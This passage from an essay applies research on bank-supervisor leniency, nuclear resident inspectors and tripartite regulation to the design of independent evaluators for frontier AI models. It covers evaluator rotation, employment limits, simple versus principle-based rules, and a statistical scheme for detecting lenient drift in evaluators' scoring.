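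In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied these ratings from 1996 to 2010 and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Federal supervisors issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors issued 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

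This comparison is credible because examiners rotate on a fixed schedule. Agarwal and colleagues could compare each bank with itself, and there is no reason a bank's condition should repeatedly worsen just as a federal examination is due. A simple comparison of state and national banks might only show that weak banks prefer certain supervisors, since banks choose their charters. And if federal examiners came whenever a bank looked shaky, they would issue more downgrades without being any stricter. The gap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for each bank's size, profits and capital.

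Banks also seemed to prepare for the tougher federal examiners. Their expenses, profits and reported bad loans began to change in the two quarters before those examiners arrived. If banks were adjusting their accounts to earn a better federal rating, the true difference in strictness is larger than the measured one.

A difference in strictness doesn't establish which supervisor was right. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, made this point in a letter about the first draft and argued that state examiners balance the federal view with knowledge of local conditions. It also objected that the examinations were not independent, because state and federal examiners share findings and often attend each other's meetings with a bank. This cooperation is a reason to doubt the exact size of the gap, but it should bring the ratings closer together, so it does not easily explain why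 they differed so regularly.

What later happened to the banks partly answers the first objection. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much harsher a bank's past federal ratings were than its state ratings went with about a 40% higher chance of severe difficulty later. This result held when Agarwal and colleagues controlled for the amount of disagreement in either direction, which helps address the possibility that complicated banks cause both disagreement and trouble. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues concede that none of this proves leniency caused the failures. They found no sign that federal strictness reduced lending, at least in the short run.

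In the first draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) listed capture by the industry among the possible causes of the leniency. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), reports no support for supervisors' self-interest as an explanation, including the revolving door. States whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were less lenient. Concern for the local economy mattered most. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. An investigator who had seen only the ratings could easily have blamed the wrong cause.

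### Two evaluators and the same model

The British and American AI evaluators could make a cleaner comparison than the bank supervisors because they could test identical copies of a model in the same week. Two teams can't examine one bank at the same time without one affecting the other. Neither evaluator should learn the other's result before recording its own. A persistent gap between their results would show that they applied different standards. To find out which was too lenient, someone would have to follow the models after release.

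The developer must not choose which evaluator tests its model. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks set up in states with more lenient supervisors, and a voluntary system gives AI developers a similar choice. Comparing two evaluators' results would be misleading if one had four days for testing and the other had two months.

It would be better for both evaluators to test every important model than to take turns. State-chartered banks used to face both supervisors at each examination. When the supervisors began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, apparently because the stricter supervisor now examined them only half the time. Joint coverage costs more, and the evaluators might save money by sharing software, but if they also shared the questions and the scoring guide, any mistakes in those would affect both evaluations.

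The effect of unemployment suggests that an evaluator whose government depends on the AI industry for jobs and investment may be most lenient when the industry is in trouble, even if no company asks it to be. A foreign evaluator would have less reason to protect those jobs, so a gap between the two evaluators' results may be most likely during a downturn.

Researchers can do this kind of check without full publication. Economists could study confidential bank ratings because the Federal Reserve gave them access. Governments could give researchers similar access to unpublished AI evaluations, under the same confidentiality rules as the evaluators.

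### Rotation, later jobs and pay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, normally at least two, at each operating nuclear power plant. They work on site and see the staff every day, so they learn far more than a visitor would but may also become too friendly with the people they inspect. The Commission has traditionally limited each inspector to seven years at one plant. This is long enough to learn how a plant works, but having to move makes the job less attractive. Because the limit covers every inspector, we can't compare those who rotate with those who stay.

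An embedded AI evaluator would be in much the same position. A seven-year limit would be very long in a field where models change within months, but rotating evaluators every few weeks would waste most of what they had learned about a company's systems. Staggered terms of a year or two would let a new evaluator work beside someone who already knew the developer.

Limits on later employment are meant to stop evaluators from favouring a developer in the hope of a job. A narrow rule could bar evaluators for a year only from developers whose models they had recently tested. A conditional rule could be narrower still and apply only after a favourable report, since the revolving-door model depends on the firm rewarding clean reports. But in that model's example, five-sixths of the officials with clean reports had honestly found nothing, so the rule would mostly restrict people who had done their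 job. It might also tempt evaluators to exaggerate a fault so that they could still work for the developer.

Higher pay is a weak protection against favours if officials receive it whatever they report, because it only gives them more to lose if they are dismissed. If an official who hides proof has a 10% chance of dismissal, a salary premium would have to be worth more than 150 over the rest of a career to outweigh a favour worth 15. Higher pay does more to keep able people in government. The bank data suggest that how an agency spends its money also matters. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no consistent difference.

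De Chiara and colleagues propose letting a firm that would otherwise try to win over the supervisor skip the examination if it accepts suitable terms in advance, which avoids paying for favourable behaviour. In the collusion example, a low-cost developer that submits to an examination has a 50% chance of keeping a rent of 30, so it expects 15. The government can offer the developer 51 for 18 rounds of safety work, which cost the developer 36 and leave it the same 15. A high-cost developer would lose money on that offer, so it chooses the examination. The government still has to promise the evaluator a bonus for proof of low costs, but never pays it because no low-cost developer is examined. The average public surplus rises from 133.56 to 137.25, as high as with an evaluator who is always honest.

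This works only if the firm and the supervisor don't make a deal before the examination. De Chiara and colleagues consider that a good reason to keep reassigning supervisors. It also works only for hidden costs, not hidden dangers, so letting a developer skip safety tests this way would be reckless.

### Rules that a regulator can check

A simple rule leaves less room for arguments the regulator can't follow. Officials can easily check whether an evaluator had 20 working days with a model, but they may need months to decide whether a safety case is convincing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they quickly go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording of a rule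 rather than its purpose.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, supervise developers closely and add more rules as they learn. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which is plausible for a new technology. However, capture by sophistication happens when officials judge practices they don't fully understand. A government that starts with principles therefore also needs a few plain minimum requirements that officials can't waive, whatever developers argue.

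Research on bank examiners gives some idea of how much judgement to allow. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied 13,020 examinations between 1998 and 2020. Personal differences between examiners were about 20% larger than the gap between federal and state agencies. At each examination, a sound bank had a 4.2% chance of getting an unsatisfactory rating purely because of who examined it.

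Examiners predicted trouble better than a formula based on the bank's accounts, so replacing their judgement with the formula would have made predictions worse. But the examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. The best predictions came from letting examiners rate each part of a bank and then combining the ratings with fixed weights. An AI agency could similarly let experts judge each test but set in advance how their judgements lead to a decision. It should probably keep a separate pass mark for each danger, so that a good score on one can't offset a bad score on another.

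### A third party at the table

Many of these remedies, such as rotating staff or limiting their discretion, make capture harder but also make it harder for regulators and firms to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out in *Tripartism* (1991) that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate often help capture too. When the same people deal with each other for years and officials have some discretion, a firm can admit a fault and expect fair treatment, but officials can also get used to overlooking faults.

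Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship between the regulator and the firm and add a public-interest group to it. The group would get the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to take the firm to court. A firm that wins over the regulator would then gain much less, because the group could see what the regulator had overlooked and act on it. They don't want to remove all industry influence, because some of it is useful, for example when a firm makes an agency consider costs it had ignored.

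For frontier AI, the group could be a non-profit with security-cleared staff who see unpublished results and attend the meetings where developers ask for changes. The power to sue would mean little in Britain or at the American federal level until a law gave developers duties that the group could enforce. Even without that power, an official would find it harder to drop a finding that an outsider had already read. However, information could leak, and developers might say less in front of a critic. A group that wanted to stop AI development altogether might also oppose reasonable compromises.

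The main objection is that developers can capture the watchdog too, through donations, jobs or friendships. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the position should be contestable, so that other groups can compete to replace a holder that has become lenient. A developer would then have to win over every group that might take the position next. This reply is weaker for AI, because few groups have the necessary skills and rivals can't see the secret results that would expose the holder's leniency. Fixed terms would help if each group had to hand its full records to its successor, which would have a strong incentive to look for what the last one had missed.

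### Looking for drift

None of these remedies is certain to work, so governments also need a way to notice drift. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture often want to abolish an agency when they could repair it. A routine check can direct attention to a particular test or decision. It has four steps:

1. Before testing begins, the evaluator records its thresholds and pass marks, along with the kind of evidence that would justify changing them.
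2. It logs every request for a change, including those it refuses, with the requester, the reason and the evidence.
3. A second team rescores a random sample of tests without seeing the developer's claims or the first team's scores.
4. Someone compares the evaluator's approvals with what the models did after release.

The log should also list new evidence that led to no change, because keeping a threshold the same despite new evidence can also be a form of drift. An evaluator's director could leave out embarrassing entries or choose a friendly second team, so a public auditor should keep the log and pick the sample.

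Suppose an evaluator tests the models of five developers for two dangers, which gives ten comparisons a year. In each, the second team rescores 40 tests. At half a day per test, this takes 200 working days, or roughly one person's year. Honest teams will sometimes disagree, so what matters is the direction. In developer A's cyberattack tests, the teams disagree about ten results, and the first team was the more lenient in eight of them. If the teams were equally strict, each disagreement could go either way, and the chance of eight or more lenient ones would be

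(45 + 10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 5.5%

The evaluator therefore investigates a comparison whenever at least eight of its ten disagreements are lenient. Even if none of the ten comparisons has drifted, at least one will raise a false alarm in 43% of years. If one has drifted so that three-quarters of its disagreements are lenient, the rule detects the drift 53% of the time. The other nine produce an average of 0.49 false alarms a year, so an alarm is only slightly more likely to be real than false.

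| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year, from nine sound comparisons | Chance of catching the one that drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 disagreements lenient | 0.49 | 53% |
| 9 of 10 disagreements lenient | 0.10 | 24% |
| 15 of 20 disagreements lenient, over two years | 0.19 for each two-year check | 62% |

A stricter rule avoids most false alarms but misses three-quarters of real drift. Waiting for a second year's sample reduces both kinds of error, though a developer may have released several models by then. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If many tests come from one model, a single misunderstanding could affect them all, and false alarms would be more common.

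An alarm should start an inquiry, beginning with the log. Suppose the log shows that developer A asked the evaluator to count an attack as successful only if the model completed every step, and that the evaluator agreed without new evidence. If this change accounts for six of the eight lenient scores, those six reflect drift. A second alarm, over developer B's biology tests, might instead come from one unusually strict member of the second team. The bank examiners' personal differences suggest that such cases would be common, so the evaluator should assign scorers at random and change them regularly.

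The second team may also be wrong because it lacked an explanation only the developer could give. After recording its scores, it should read the developer's claims and note which scores it would change and why. If both teams miss the same problem, their scores will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error, which is a reason to include scorers from another country's evaluator.

The comparison with later incidents could reveal a shared blind spot, but it is slow. Suppose that over three years the evaluator approves 30 models under its original tests and 30 under tests it loosened at developers' request. One model in the first group and three in the second cause serious incidents. If the groups were equally safe, at least three of the four incidents would still fall in the second group 31% of the time, so this is very weak evidence. Smaller failures, such as a confirmed way around a model's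 safeguards, are more informative because there are more of them. With 4 in the first group and 12 in the second, the corresponding chance is about 4%. Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem because too few banks had failed, so they counted banks in severe trouble instead.

The evaluator would still have to adjust for how many people used each model, since popular models attract more attackers and more reports. The comparison can reveal leniency but not excessive strictness, because if a developer withholds a model after a bad result, nobody learns whether it would have been safe.
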